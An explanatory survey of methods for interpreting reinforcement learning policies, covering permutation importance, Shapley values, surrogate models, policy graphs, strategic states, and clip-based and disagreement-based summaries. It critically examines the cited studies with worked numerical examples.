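Suppose a surrogate for the car also receives the model of the car ahead, which has hundreds of possible values. The car model gets an importance of 1.6, and the speed gets only 1.0. When the actions are shuffled, the car model's importance averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the speed's averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A score of 1.6 or more for the car model would therefore occur by chance about 12% of the time, but a score of 1.0 or more for the speed only about 0.003% of the time. There is strong evidence only that the speed matters, although it ranks lower.

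The correction is for fitted models. If shuffling an input of the trained network itself changes its action, the network does use that input. The correction can also be too lenient for policies, because recorded actions come in long stretches of the same action, which shuffling breaks up. Slowly changing inputs may then look more significant than they are.

### Shapley values for an action

Shuffling tests an input while all the others keep their values. Shapley values instead average the input's contribution over every set of other inputs that might be known. Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill and none can do so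 alone, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3.

For an input i among n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C of inputs that leaves out i, and v(C) is the payoff from C. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in C come before i in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in payoff when i joins, over all possible orders.

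For a policy, the payoff is the probability of an action a to someone who knows only some of the inputs:

v(C) = Σ P(s′ | s_C) π(a|s′),

where s_C stands for the known inputs and P(s′ | s_C) is the probability that the policy is in state s′ given those inputs.

Suppose the car holds its speed because the gap is long and the speed is high. With the same frequencies as before, it does so in 14% of visited states. That rises to 20% if we know only that the gap is long, to 70% if we know only that the speed is high, and to 100% if we know both. Learning the gap adds 6 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the speed, so its Shapley value is the average, 18 points. Learning the speed adds 56 or 80 points, so its Shapley value is 68. The two values add up to 86, the difference between 100% and 14%.

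Shapley values always add up in this way. They also give equal credit to inputs that contribute equally, give none to inputs that never contribute, and combine linearly when payoffs are combined. No other way of sharing credit has all these properties.

A network can't run with an input missing, so each hidden input needs a value. Setting a hidden gap to 0 would mean the car is touching the one ahead. Drawing each hidden input separately could pair a short gap with unlit brake lights, and the network's action in such a state may be arbitrary. The formula for v(C) avoids both problems by averaging only over states the policy visits.

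But filling in the inputs this way can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose the car brakes only because of the gap, the gap is short in 30% of states, and the brake lights are bright in exactly those states. The lights then predict the action as well as the gap does, so each gets 35 of the 70 points of credit for braking. Drawing the hidden inputs independently of the known ones would give all 70 points to the gap. That would be more useful for predicting how the car will act behind a lorry with broken lights, even though this method relies on states the policy never visits.

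The payoff also has to match the question. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (its choice of action), its outcomes (such as the reward it collects) and its predictions of those outcomes. An input can be decisive for one of these and irrelevant to another, as when the speed determines whether the car holds or accelerates but hardly affects its return. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), argues that previous uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete and overlooked the agent's performance.

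Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input. Sixteen inputs have 65,536 sets, and each set needs its own average over states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, which approximates the values, including for agents that are still changing.

### Inputs that matter only together

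Shapley values explain one state at a time. To rank inputs for the whole policy, researchers usually average their absolute Shapley values over many states. Neither this ranking nor one from permutation importance shows the condition under which a policy changes its action.

Suppose a robot at a junction turns when exactly one of two lamps is on. Each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. The last two columns give each lamp's Shapley value for turning:

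| Lamp A | Lamp B | Action | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | go straight | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| off | on | turn | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| on | off | turn | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| on | on | go straight | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Shuffling lamp A changes its value in half of the states, and every change flips the action, so agreement falls from 100% to 50%. Shuffling lamp B has the same effect, and both lamps have an average absolute Shapley value of 0.25. The lamps therefore tie on both measures, and the ranking doesn't show that the robot compares them.

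A robot that turns when the lamps match would get identical scores, although it does the opposite in every state. The signed values in the table distinguish the two robots, but a reader with the whole table can already see the condition from the actions. More data would not help, because the scores for these lamps are already exact. Someone who wants to know when the robot turns needs a rule such as "turn if exactly one lamp is on."

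### From Shapley values to a boundary

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use Shapley values to find such conditions. Their method, SILVER, has five steps:

1. Run the policy and calculate the Shapley values of all the inputs in each recorded state.
2. Treat each state's values as a point, and sort the points into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find boundary points, which are about equally far from the centres of two clusters.
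4. Look up the states that these points came from.
5. Fit a linear formula to those states, and use it as the border between the two actions.

For CartPole, one of the resulting policies pushes the cart left if

−0.193x − 0.523v − θ − ω + 0.0014 > 0

and right otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. So the cart moves right when the pole leans or falls to the right, unless its own position and velocity outweigh this. Li and colleagues derived formulas from three networks, and all three earned the maximum return of 500 in ten test runs.

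The results on MountainCar are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that two of the three formulas outperformed their networks, and that all three gave steadier returns. One of these two formulas accelerates left only if

0.35x − v − 0.3 > 0.

In the standard version of the task, position never exceeds 0.6 and velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so this condition could never hold. The car would always accelerate right, which is not enough to climb the hill. The same is true of the other formula. Li and colleagues presumably rescaled the inputs, and readers would need to know how to tell from the formulas when the car changes direction.

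The clusters may also fail to match the actions. For a policy with two actions coded as −1 and 1, the Shapley values in a state add up to the action minus the average action. The points for the two actions therefore lie on two parallel planes, which Li and colleagues use to prove that a border between them exists. But the clustering step groups points by their distance from each other, not by the sum of each point's Shapley values. If a car sometimes brakes because of a short gap and sometimes because of ice, these two kinds of braking could end up in different clusters. The boundary points would then separate two reasons for braking rather than separate braking from driving on.

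More actions make this worse, because one state can lie near several clusters. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore labeled each boundary state with the action the original policy takes there. They tested this on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, using a network that condenses the images into 16 numbers. They found one boundary point for each pair of actions, which gave 36 points for Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions and 153 for RoadRunner's 18. They fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to these points.

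The labels are now correct, but 36 states are very few for describing how nine actions depend on 16 inputs. The method also picks states near the borders, so the sample may contain few typical ones. One logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man matched 82.9% of the policy's actions but played badly. On RoadRunner, a decision tree matched only 54.7% but did slightly better than the original policy.

### Fitting every visited state

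ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary points and fits the same three kinds of model to all the states that the policy visits. It still calculates Shapley values, but uses them only to rank the inputs by importance, not to fit the models. These surrogate models are therefore ordinary imitations of the policy, like the trees in earlier sections.

The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's:

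| Game | Training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

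Linear regression does badly because it predicts an action's number and rounds the result. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the policy fired the left engine in some states and the right engine in other, similar states, the regression may predict 2 for a state like these and fire the main engine. Its weights are also hard to interpret because they depend on how the actions are numbered. Logistic regression avoids both problems by giving each action its own score.

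The table leaves out A2C for the Atari games because those two policies never changed their action. The Ms. Pac-Man policy took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so its decision tree shrank to a single leaf. That leaf fully describes what the policy did in those runs, and it would show a developer that training had probably gone wrong. The Shapley values are close to zero because no input can change the probability of an action the policy always takes. These values don't prove that the network ignores its inputs, because it might act differently in states it didn't reach.

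The other Atari trees have real conditions, but nobody knows what they refer to. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The policy takes action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 states in that leaf. But the features are outputs of the image network, and the tree doesn't show whether feature 13 responds to a ghost, a wall or Ms. Pac-Man's own position, so a player watching the screen couldn't use the rule to predict the next move. Qian and colleagues had a language model turn the path into prose, but the result only restated which features had passed their thresholds.

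Such a split does narrow the search. Someone could compare frames where feature 13 is just above and just below 0.81, or move a ghost and see whether the feature changes. Until someone does this, the tree's condition can be checked only by running the network.

LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities, so its trees are much more informative. For all three training algorithms, the lander's vertical velocity had the largest average Shapley value. The tree for the PPO policy also shows how the policy uses this input. In one branch, the lander fires its main engine when its vertical velocity is −0.1 or lower and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. Qian and colleagues print only the top three levels of each tree, but the returns in the table belong to the full trees, so readers don't know how well the printed versions describe the policies.

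### Giving costly actions more weight

A logistic regression for more than two actions, also called a softmax regression, can only imitate part of what a neural network does. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, train one to be right about the actions that affect the return most. They use the advantage

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which is how much better or worse an action is than following the original policy. The surrogate π̂ then maximises, over the recorded states and all actions, the total of

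π̂(a|s) × A(s,a) − η × (π̂(a|s) − π(a|s))².

The first term penalises actions that would reduce the return, and the second penalises any departure from the policy's probabilities. The constant η sets the balance between them.

If the policy brakes behind the slowing lorry from the earlier example, the advantages are 0 for braking, −5 for holding and −150 for accelerating, so accelerating is a much worse mistake than holding. VIPER, the tree method, would give this state a weight of 150 and treat holding and accelerating as equally bad. Unlike VIPER, Dispoto and colleagues' method also needs only one set of recordings, as long as it includes the values of all the actions.

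The two terms come from a lower bound on the surrogate's return, but the bound guarantees little in practice. It subtracts the squared difference between the policies, multiplied by a factor of γ/(2(1 − γ)³). This factor is 495,000 when γ is 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if, in every state, the policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in total. The method replaces the factor with η, which was 0.01 or 0.001 in the control experiments.

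In one of those experiments, the agent balanced a pole by choosing among 100 numbered actions, many of which applied nearly the same force. Adding the advantage gave higher and steadier returns than imitation alone, probably because the surrogate did not have to reproduce arbitrary choices between equivalent actions. On a version of MountainCar with 50 actions, where small errors matter less, imitation alone was enough.

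Dispoto and colleagues also explained an agent that trades a financial asset. A standard importance score rated most of the agent's inputs highly, but only two stood out in the softmax regression, the volumes that traders offered to buy and to sell at the best current prices. Their weights were about equal in size and opposite in sign, which amounts to a simple rule of buying when the buying volume is larger and selling when the selling volume is larger.

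A ranking would show that these two volumes are equally important but not that the agent compares them. Signed weights can express the comparison because it is linear, but they can't express the robot's lamp rule. A logistic regression on the two lamps would get at most three of the four cases right. It is also unclear how fully the trading rule describes the original agent, because Dispoto and colleagues compared the two policies' profits, not their individual trades.

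### Units inside the network

Scores for the current inputs leave out a network's memory. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, so its action can depend on information that is no longer in the input. Researchers can search these numbers for human-readable conditions.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They coloured the text by the value of one memory cell at a time. One cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. Another tracked the position within a line, and others responded to if-statements or to the depth of nested code. Many cells had no pattern that the researchers could interpret. Even when a cell's activity matches a condition, that doesn't prove the network uses the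 cell to make its predictions.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's behavior depends on plans held in its memory. Their agent used a recurrent network to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple linear classifiers to read from its memory, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They could then steer the agent onto a different route by changing its memory along the vectors the classifiers had learned, which is evidence that the agent acts on these plans. But the researchers had to guess in advance which conditions to look for, so the agent may also rely on others they did not test.

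## Summaries made of state groups, landmarks and clips

The rules, formulas and rankings in earlier sections treat each state separately. They can show that the car brakes at a gap of 15 metres, but not what it usually does next or which states it is heading for. Other methods summarise how a policy behaves over time by mapping the stages it passes through, identifying the states it heads for, or showing short recordings of its behaviour.

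### Graphs of abstract states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) describes a policy as a graph, called an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states in which the policy takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Ideally, the policy would act alike from every state in a group, both now and at every later step. Checking this directly would mean predicting the future of every state, so the algorithm instead compares the states' values, V(s), the expected return from each state s. States with the same action and similar values probably have similar futures.

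The algorithm needs a deterministic policy, a set of recorded steps, and features that are either true or false:

1. Put all the states that receive the same action into one group.
2. Score every feature in every group by how strongly it affects V(s).
3. Find the highest score, and split that group in two according to that feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no score is above a threshold.
5. Count how often the policy moves from each group to each of the others, and turn the counts into probabilities.

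If a feature is true in a share p of a group's states, its score is

|average V where it is true − average V where it is false| × √(p(1 − p)).

In one of Topin and Veloso's examples, an agent makes an item, say a chair, out of parts. A chair takes a frame and some wood. A frame also takes wood, and making anything uses up its parts. The agent can also make a stool, but that doesn't help it make a chair. It receives a penalty of 1 for every step that doesn't finish the chair.

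The agent fetches wood whenever it has none. The value of these states is −1 if it already has a frame and −3 if it doesn't. If half of them have a frame, the frame's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the stool's score is 0. With a threshold below 1, the algorithm splits the group according to the frame:

| Group | Has a frame | Has wood | Action | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | fetch wood | B |
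| B | no | yes | make a frame | C |
| C | yes | no | fetch wood | D |
| D | yes | yes | make the chair | finished |

A rule would show only that the agent fetches wood when it has none. The graph also shows that fetching wood serves two purposes, since the wood goes into a frame in group A and into the chair in group C.

The threshold determines whether a reader sees this. Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1 in their tests and split only groups that scored above it, so A and C would stay together here. The merged group would appear to lead to B half the time and D the other half, although the frame determines which one comes next. Topin and Veloso interpret the score as the expected change in value when a feature flips, but the square root is never more than 0.5, so the score is at most half of that change.

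Each group has an if-and-only-if condition made up of its action and the values of the features used to split it. For group A, the condition is "the agent fetches wood and has no frame." A recorded state is in the group exactly when it meets this condition. The stool appears in no condition, so a reader can tell that the agent ignores it.

But because the condition includes the action, it doesn't show when the agent takes that action. A reader has to look for what the group's states have in common, which for A is having neither wood nor a frame. Sometimes the states have nothing in common. For example, the robot in the previous section turns when exactly one of two lamps is on. If all the states where it turns have the same value, the algorithm never splits them, and the condition is just "the robot turns."

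Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on similar production tasks with 15 items, which have 32,768 states. They checked whether each graph correctly classified features as important or unimportant in a given state. Graphs built from 10% of the non-terminal states were right over 93% of the time, and those built from 80% were right 98.7% of the time. They attribute the errors to the greedy splitting, which takes the best split available at each step. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many features matter in a typical state, because if only two of the 15 do, calling every feature unimportant would be right 87% of the time.

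The graphs also predicted the agent's later actions. These predictions were consistently correct when each action had a fixed result, but when results were partly random, accuracy fell steadily for actions further in the future. Each arrow's probability is an average over a whole group of states, so errors build up over several steps.

The graphs stayed small even for large tasks. Topin and Veloso tried tasks with between 32 and about a billion states. Each additional item doubles the number of states, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. However, they calculated the values exactly. Values estimated by a neural network contain errors, which could create false splits or hide real ones. They also didn't test whether people understand the graphs.

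### Landmarks on the policy's path

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* groups states by where the policy is likely to go from them, even if it takes different actions in those states. The method, called SSX, then picks out "strategic states" that the policy passes through when moving from one group to another.

SSX first finds the most likely path between every pair of states. It gives each move a length of −log(probability), so that the shortest path is also the most likely one. For example, a path of two moves with a probability of 0.9 each has a length of 0.21, which is shorter than a single move with a probability of 0.5, whose length is 0.69.

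For each state s and group Φ, SSX then counts C(s,Φ), the number of these paths that start in the group, end outside it and pass through s. It looks for the groups that minimise the sum, over all states, of

(distance of s from the centre of its group)² − η × C(s,Φ).

The distances come from spectral clustering, which places well-connected states close together. The second term favours assigning a state to a group if many of the paths out of that group pass through it, and η sets the weight of this term. Within each group, SSX chooses the strategic states one at a time, favouring states with a high C but penalising the choice of two states that the policy easily moves between.

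Luss and colleagues tried this on an 11-by-11 grid with four rooms and a goal in the top right corner. The groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. In the two rooms next to the one with the goal, the door leading to the goal ranked highest.

Grouping the same squares by action, as VIPER's decision trees do, gives scattered groups. Suppose a room's only exit is a door in its right-hand wall, and the agent goes right from squares level with the door and up from squares below it. Grouping by action separates these squares and shows the agent's next move, while grouping by path puts them together and shows that the agent is heading for the door. A border between two path groups therefore marks a change of destination, and the agent may cross it without changing direction. Likewise, two policies that reach the same door by different routes may have identical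 strategic states.

In larger games, SSX considers only the states within six or eight moves of a starting state, so Luss and colleagues call its explanations local. The results depend somewhat on that starting state. When the researchers removed three pieces of food from the starting board in a small Pac-Man game, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state shifted by an average of 0.63 squares.

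Luss and colleagues also tested whether people could work out a policy's goal from these explanations. They trained one Pac-Man policy to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. For each explanation, participants said which policy it described or that it was unclear. Each person answered ten questions with SSX and ten with VIPER's rules, drawn as pictures. The researchers received 37 responses and removed five probable duplicates. Participants were right significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of its explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's.

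The question favoured SSX, since a method that looks for intermediate goals should help people recognise a goal. The study did not test whether people could predict Pac-Man's next move, which VIPER's rules give directly. Some of SSX's advantage may also come from the pictures. SSX showed complete scenes from the game, while each VIPER rule came with three separate boards for the possible positions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the power pill.

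### Clips of important moments

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) shows people clips of the agent and leaves them to draw their own conclusions. The algorithm runs the agent for 50 games and scores each state by the gap between its best and worst action values. It keeps clips of the five highest-scoring states, spaced so that they don't overlap. Each clip lasts 40 steps and continues for ten steps after the high-scoring state, so viewers see what led up to the decision and what followed.

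The five clips may all show nearly the same situation, so Amir and Amir also offer a version with a diversity rule. Suppose a summary has room for three clips and already contains two of the car behind a slowing lorry, with scores of 150 and 140, and one of the car merging onto a motorway, with a score of 60. The car then meets another slowing lorry, with a score of 120. The basic version replaces the merge, which has the lowest score. The diverse version compares the new state only with the most similar one in the summary, which is one of the two earlier lorry states. Both score higher than 120, so the merge stays.

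Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early in the game. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the diversity rule multiplied the odds of choosing the better agent by 4.2 when people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. It made no significant difference for the other pairs.

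People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. In the first experiment, they judged the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

The scores also come from the agent's own action values. A badly trained agent may wrongly assign similar values to all its actions in a dangerous state. That state would then get a low score, and the summary could omit it even though the agent fails there.

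### Deciding when to take over

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses selected states to help people decide whether to use a policy and when to take control from it. Like Mishra and colleagues, Huang and colleagues call a state critical if the best action is worth much more than a random one. They also try a second definition, in which a state is critical if the policy gives nearly all its probability to a few actions. This definition works only if training encourages the policy to act randomly where its choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, the policy may strongly favor one action in every state, making every state look critical. They found the first definition more reliable.

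To avoid repetition, they sort the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded states into ten clusters and show the most critical state in each. A viewer can then check whether the policy takes the wrong action in a critical state, treats a harmless state as critical, or fails to treat a dangerous state as critical. For example, if a car's critical states include pedestrians on marked crossings but no pedestrians elsewhere, a passenger should be ready to brake when someone crosses at an unmarked spot.

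People are much better at noticing wrong actions than missing states. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people sets of critical states from the game Pong, each set containing at most one error. Seeing a wrong action significantly lowered people's trust in the policy. Leaving out a critical state did not significantly lower trust, though that group showed a slight tendency to take control more often.

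In a second study, 60 people judged two driving policies. The better one crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640. The worse one also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. People who had seen critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one, while people who had watched a one-minute drive or seen random states did not. However, those who had seen critical states took control less often overall than the other groups, even from the worse policy, so the summaries may have made them trust it too much.

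### Clips of disagreements

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two good agents. Both agents may face the same dangerous moments and handle them identically, so their summaries would look alike even if they behave differently everywhere else. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, therefore look for moments when two agents choose different actions:

1. Run the first agent, and check in each state which action the second agent would take.
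2. When the actions differ, save the state. Let the second agent take over for a few steps, and record where it goes.
3. Return to the saved state, and let the first agent continue until the next disagreement.
4. After ten runs, swap the agents' roles and repeat.

The swap matters because the agent in charge determines which states come up. The procedure requires a simulator that can return to a saved state.

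Ten runs can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so Amitai and Amir rank them. They rescale each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1, because two agents may use very different scales. An agent's rating of a state is its highest rescaled action value there, and V(s) is the sum of both agents' ratings. If the agents' paths end in states s₁ and s₂, the importance of the disagreement is

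|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|.

Suppose the old and the retrained car are 30 metres behind another car at 20 metres per second. The old policy accelerates and the new one brakes. Ten steps later, they might rate the two results as follows:

| Result | Old policy's rating | New policy's rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| After accelerating | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| After braking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The importance is 0.7. Amitai and Amir compare the ends of the paths because some disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place, so the importance is 0.

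Adding the ratings can also hide differences in the agents' priorities. Suppose a cautious car and a fast car each rate their own result at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. The ratings for each result add up to 1.3, so the importance is again 0. Amitai and Amir hope to help people choose between cars that put more weight on safety or on speed, but this measure could leave out the clips they most need.

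The final summary contains the five most important disagreements, skipping any that overlap too much with others. Each clip shows both agents on the same screen, starting shortly before they disagree. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* collects disagreements in the same way and compares the two policies' preferences using the states each one reaches afterwards.

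### Two tests against separate summaries

Amitai and Amir compared disagreement clips with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries of each agent. In the first study, 74 people judged agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents had average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each person saw one type of summary and tried to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs. People who saw disagreement clips were right significantly more often for every pair, with p below 0.001 for both pairs that included the best agent and p = 0.018 for the other pair.

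With the separate summaries, some people thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to a single clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs. Disagreement clips make such mistakes less likely because viewers see what the other agent would have done in the same situation. This side-by-side format may account for some of the improvement. Researchers could test how much the choice of moments matters by comparing disagreement clips with side-by-side clips of randomly chosen moments.

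The second study was about how agents differ, which is closer to explaining when and why a policy behaves differently. Its 45 participants judged cars on a simulated motorway. One car earned rewards for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Participants compared the third car with each of the others and said which car showed a given trait more strongly.

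Disagreement clips significantly improved results only in the comparison with the distance-keeping car (p = 0.014). This was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show that car only in the right-hand lane, which made it look like the car that earned rewards for driving there. In the other comparison, participants did worse on one question with disagreement clips, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some clips showed the clear-lane car speeding along an empty lane, which made it seem less concerned about distance. Participants did not clearly prefer either type of summary overall. The two studies therefore support using disagreement clips to find the better of two agents, but give little evidence that they help people understand how agents differ.

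### Inferring the condition from clips

Clips don't need readable features, which is an advantage for policies that play from images. Anyone who knows the game can follow a recording. Clips also don't force the policy's behaviour into a particular form, such as straight borders or a short list of rules.

But viewers have to work out the condition. Suppose that, at a gap of 30 metres, the retrained car brakes only above 15 metres per second. Five disagreement clips show it braking at this gap, at speeds from 18 to 28 metres per second, while the old car accelerates or holds its speed. Viewers could easily conclude that the new car brakes at this gap whatever its speed. A clip of it accelerating from 10 metres per second would correct the mistake, but the method would never select that clip because the old car accelerates there too. To find the limits of a disagreement, viewers also need to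 see nearby states where the policies agree.

Rare behaviour may not appear in the clips at all. A situation that comes up in 1% of runs has only about a 10% chance of occurring in ten runs and a 39% chance in 50. If it does occur, it must still score higher than the other candidates for the five clips. Common behaviour can also be missing if each instance has little effect on the return. For example, a car that often brakes slightly on an empty road would annoy its passengers on every trip, but those moments would score far below any close call behind a lorry.

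Viewers can't tell from a summary whether the policy never does something or the algorithm just didn't select it. If they have a particular worry, such as how the car handles ice, it's better to test the car on ice in a simulator.

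## Where two policies diverge and what follows from it

Yao and colleagues look for states where two policies diverge, fit rules that describe those states, and then estimate how the change in behavior affects outcomes that users have chosen. Users can read the conditions for disagreement from these rules, but have to infer them when watching disagreement clips.

### A two-part test

Call the current policy π_b and the new one π_e. In each state s, Yao and colleagues find the most likely action under each policy, a_b and a_e, and the most likely next state, s′_b and s′_e. The state is a diverging state if both of these hold:

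1. a_b ≠ a_e, or |π_b(a_b|s) − π_e(a_e|s)| > κ_π
2. s′_b ≠ s′_e, or |P(s′_b|s,π_b) − P(s′_e|s,π_e)| > κ_P

The two constants κ are thresholds that depend on the task. The second condition removes differences that have no effect. Suppose an agent on a grid stands in a corner, and one policy moves it into the left wall while the other moves it into the wall ahead. The actions differ, but the agent stays where it is either way, so the explanation can leave this state out.

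The thresholds detect differences between policies that have the same most likely action but choose it with different probabilities. If the old car brakes with a probability of 0.95 in some state and the new one with 0.55, the state would satisfy the first condition with κ_π set to 0.3. The explanation would not show this difference, though, because the later steps name only the most likely action, which is braking for both cars.

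The researchers justify looking only at the most likely events by noting that real-life policies are often nearly deterministic, but this shortcut can fail for policies that aren't. Suppose that in some state the old car brakes 60% of the time and otherwise holds its speed, while the new one brakes 60% of the time and otherwise accelerates. The test finds no difference because braking is the most likely action for both. The second condition also removes very little when states are continuous, since two different pushes on a pedal almost never lead to exactly the same speed.

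### Runs that branch

A program can test every state in a small task, but in larger tasks Yao and colleagues test only the states that come up when the policies run. When a run reaches a state where the policies diverge, it splits into two branches. One follows the current policy and the other follows the new one, and either can split again at the next divergence. The search therefore also covers states that the agent reaches only by following the new policy at one point and the current one at another. Those states matter to anyone who might adopt only some of the changes.

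The number of runs can double with each level of splitting. Three levels give up to 8 runs and ten levels up to 1,024, so the user sets a limit. The researchers say that a low limit often yields enough diverging states.

When there is no simulator, only recordings of the current policy, the method applies the test to each recorded state. This takes less computation, but it misses divergences in states that only the new policy would reach. For example, if a new treatment policy keeps patients off a drug that the current policy always prescribes, the recordings contain no patients in their third week without it.

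### One region for each pair of actions

A list of diverging states is too long to read, so Yao and colleagues group them. They label each tested state 0 if the policies do not diverge there, and otherwise with a number that stands for a pair of actions, the old action and the new one. They then train a rule learner to predict the label from the state, and each rule defines a region. The learner is the Boolean rules by column generation method described earlier, applied in a chain that handles the rarest label first.

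The retrained car has two such regions. At gaps from 20 to below 40 metres, it brakes instead of accelerating if its speed is above 15 but below 25, and brakes instead of holding if its speed is 25 or more. The contrastive description in the first section needed only one rule because it included only the new action. Labelling pairs of old and new actions requires an extra rule here but also shows passengers what the car used to do.

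### Fitting the difference directly

Comparing surrogates of two policies to find where the policies differ works badly when the policies are similar. Suppose two policies choose between the same two actions and differ in 4% of states, and each surrogate is wrong in 5% of states, independently of the other. Out of 10,000 states, the policies agree in 9,600. Exactly one surrogate is wrong in 9.5% of those, which produces 912 false differences. The surrogates also show 362 of the 400 real differences. The comparison therefore gives 1,274 differences, 72% of which are surrogate errors.

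Fitting rules to the difference itself avoids this problem because only one fitted model can be wrong. But it has its own weakness, which later work on classifiers shows clearly. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) present DeltaXplainer, a method that labels each case by whether two classifiers disagree, fits a decision tree to the labels, and keeps the branches that predict disagreement. To test it, they trained one model on the first part of a dataset and another on all of it, after altering the second part by adding noise to some features, shuffling the values, or shifting some features by a fixed amount.

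The table shows results for a dataset on electricity prices, averaged over ten runs. Precision is the share of predicted disagreements that are real, and recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules predict.

| Alteration | Smallest leaf allowed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | one case | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 61.5 |
| Noise | 1% of cases | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
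| Shuffling | one case | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 549.6 |
| Shuffling | 1% of cases | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Shift | one case | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 45.0 |
| Shift | 1% of cases | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The accuracy of 0.95 in the second row means little, because the other figures in that row imply that the two models disagreed in only about 5% of cases. The two rules found a quarter of the disagreements, and about half of the cases they flagged were not disagreements. The same setting produced no rules on a synthetic set of loan applications because noise changed the model very little, so an empty explanation does not mean that two models are the same.

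The rules did much better after a shift than after noise, because the disagreements after a shift lay close together. A deliberate change to a policy, such as earlier braking at speed, probably resembles the shift more than the noise. The side effects of retraining may be scattered, and rules are likely to miss many of them.

Rules that describe a difference can also hint at its cause. One rule for the loan models applied to well-paid applicants older than about 110. No real applicant is that old, but the researchers had shifted the ages in the later data, and the rule identified the region created by that shift.

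Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, raise a different objection to direct fitting. A rule about the difference does not show where in each model's logic the difference arises. They propose a joint surrogate tree, which imitates both models at once. The two imitations share their tests near the root and separate only when one more test would perfectly sort the remaining cases for one of the models. The regions of difference are the pairs of overlapping leaves that give different actions. For the two cars, the trees might share the test "gap below 20," since both cars brake there, and then separate, so the reader sees that the cars agree about short gaps before learning where they differ.

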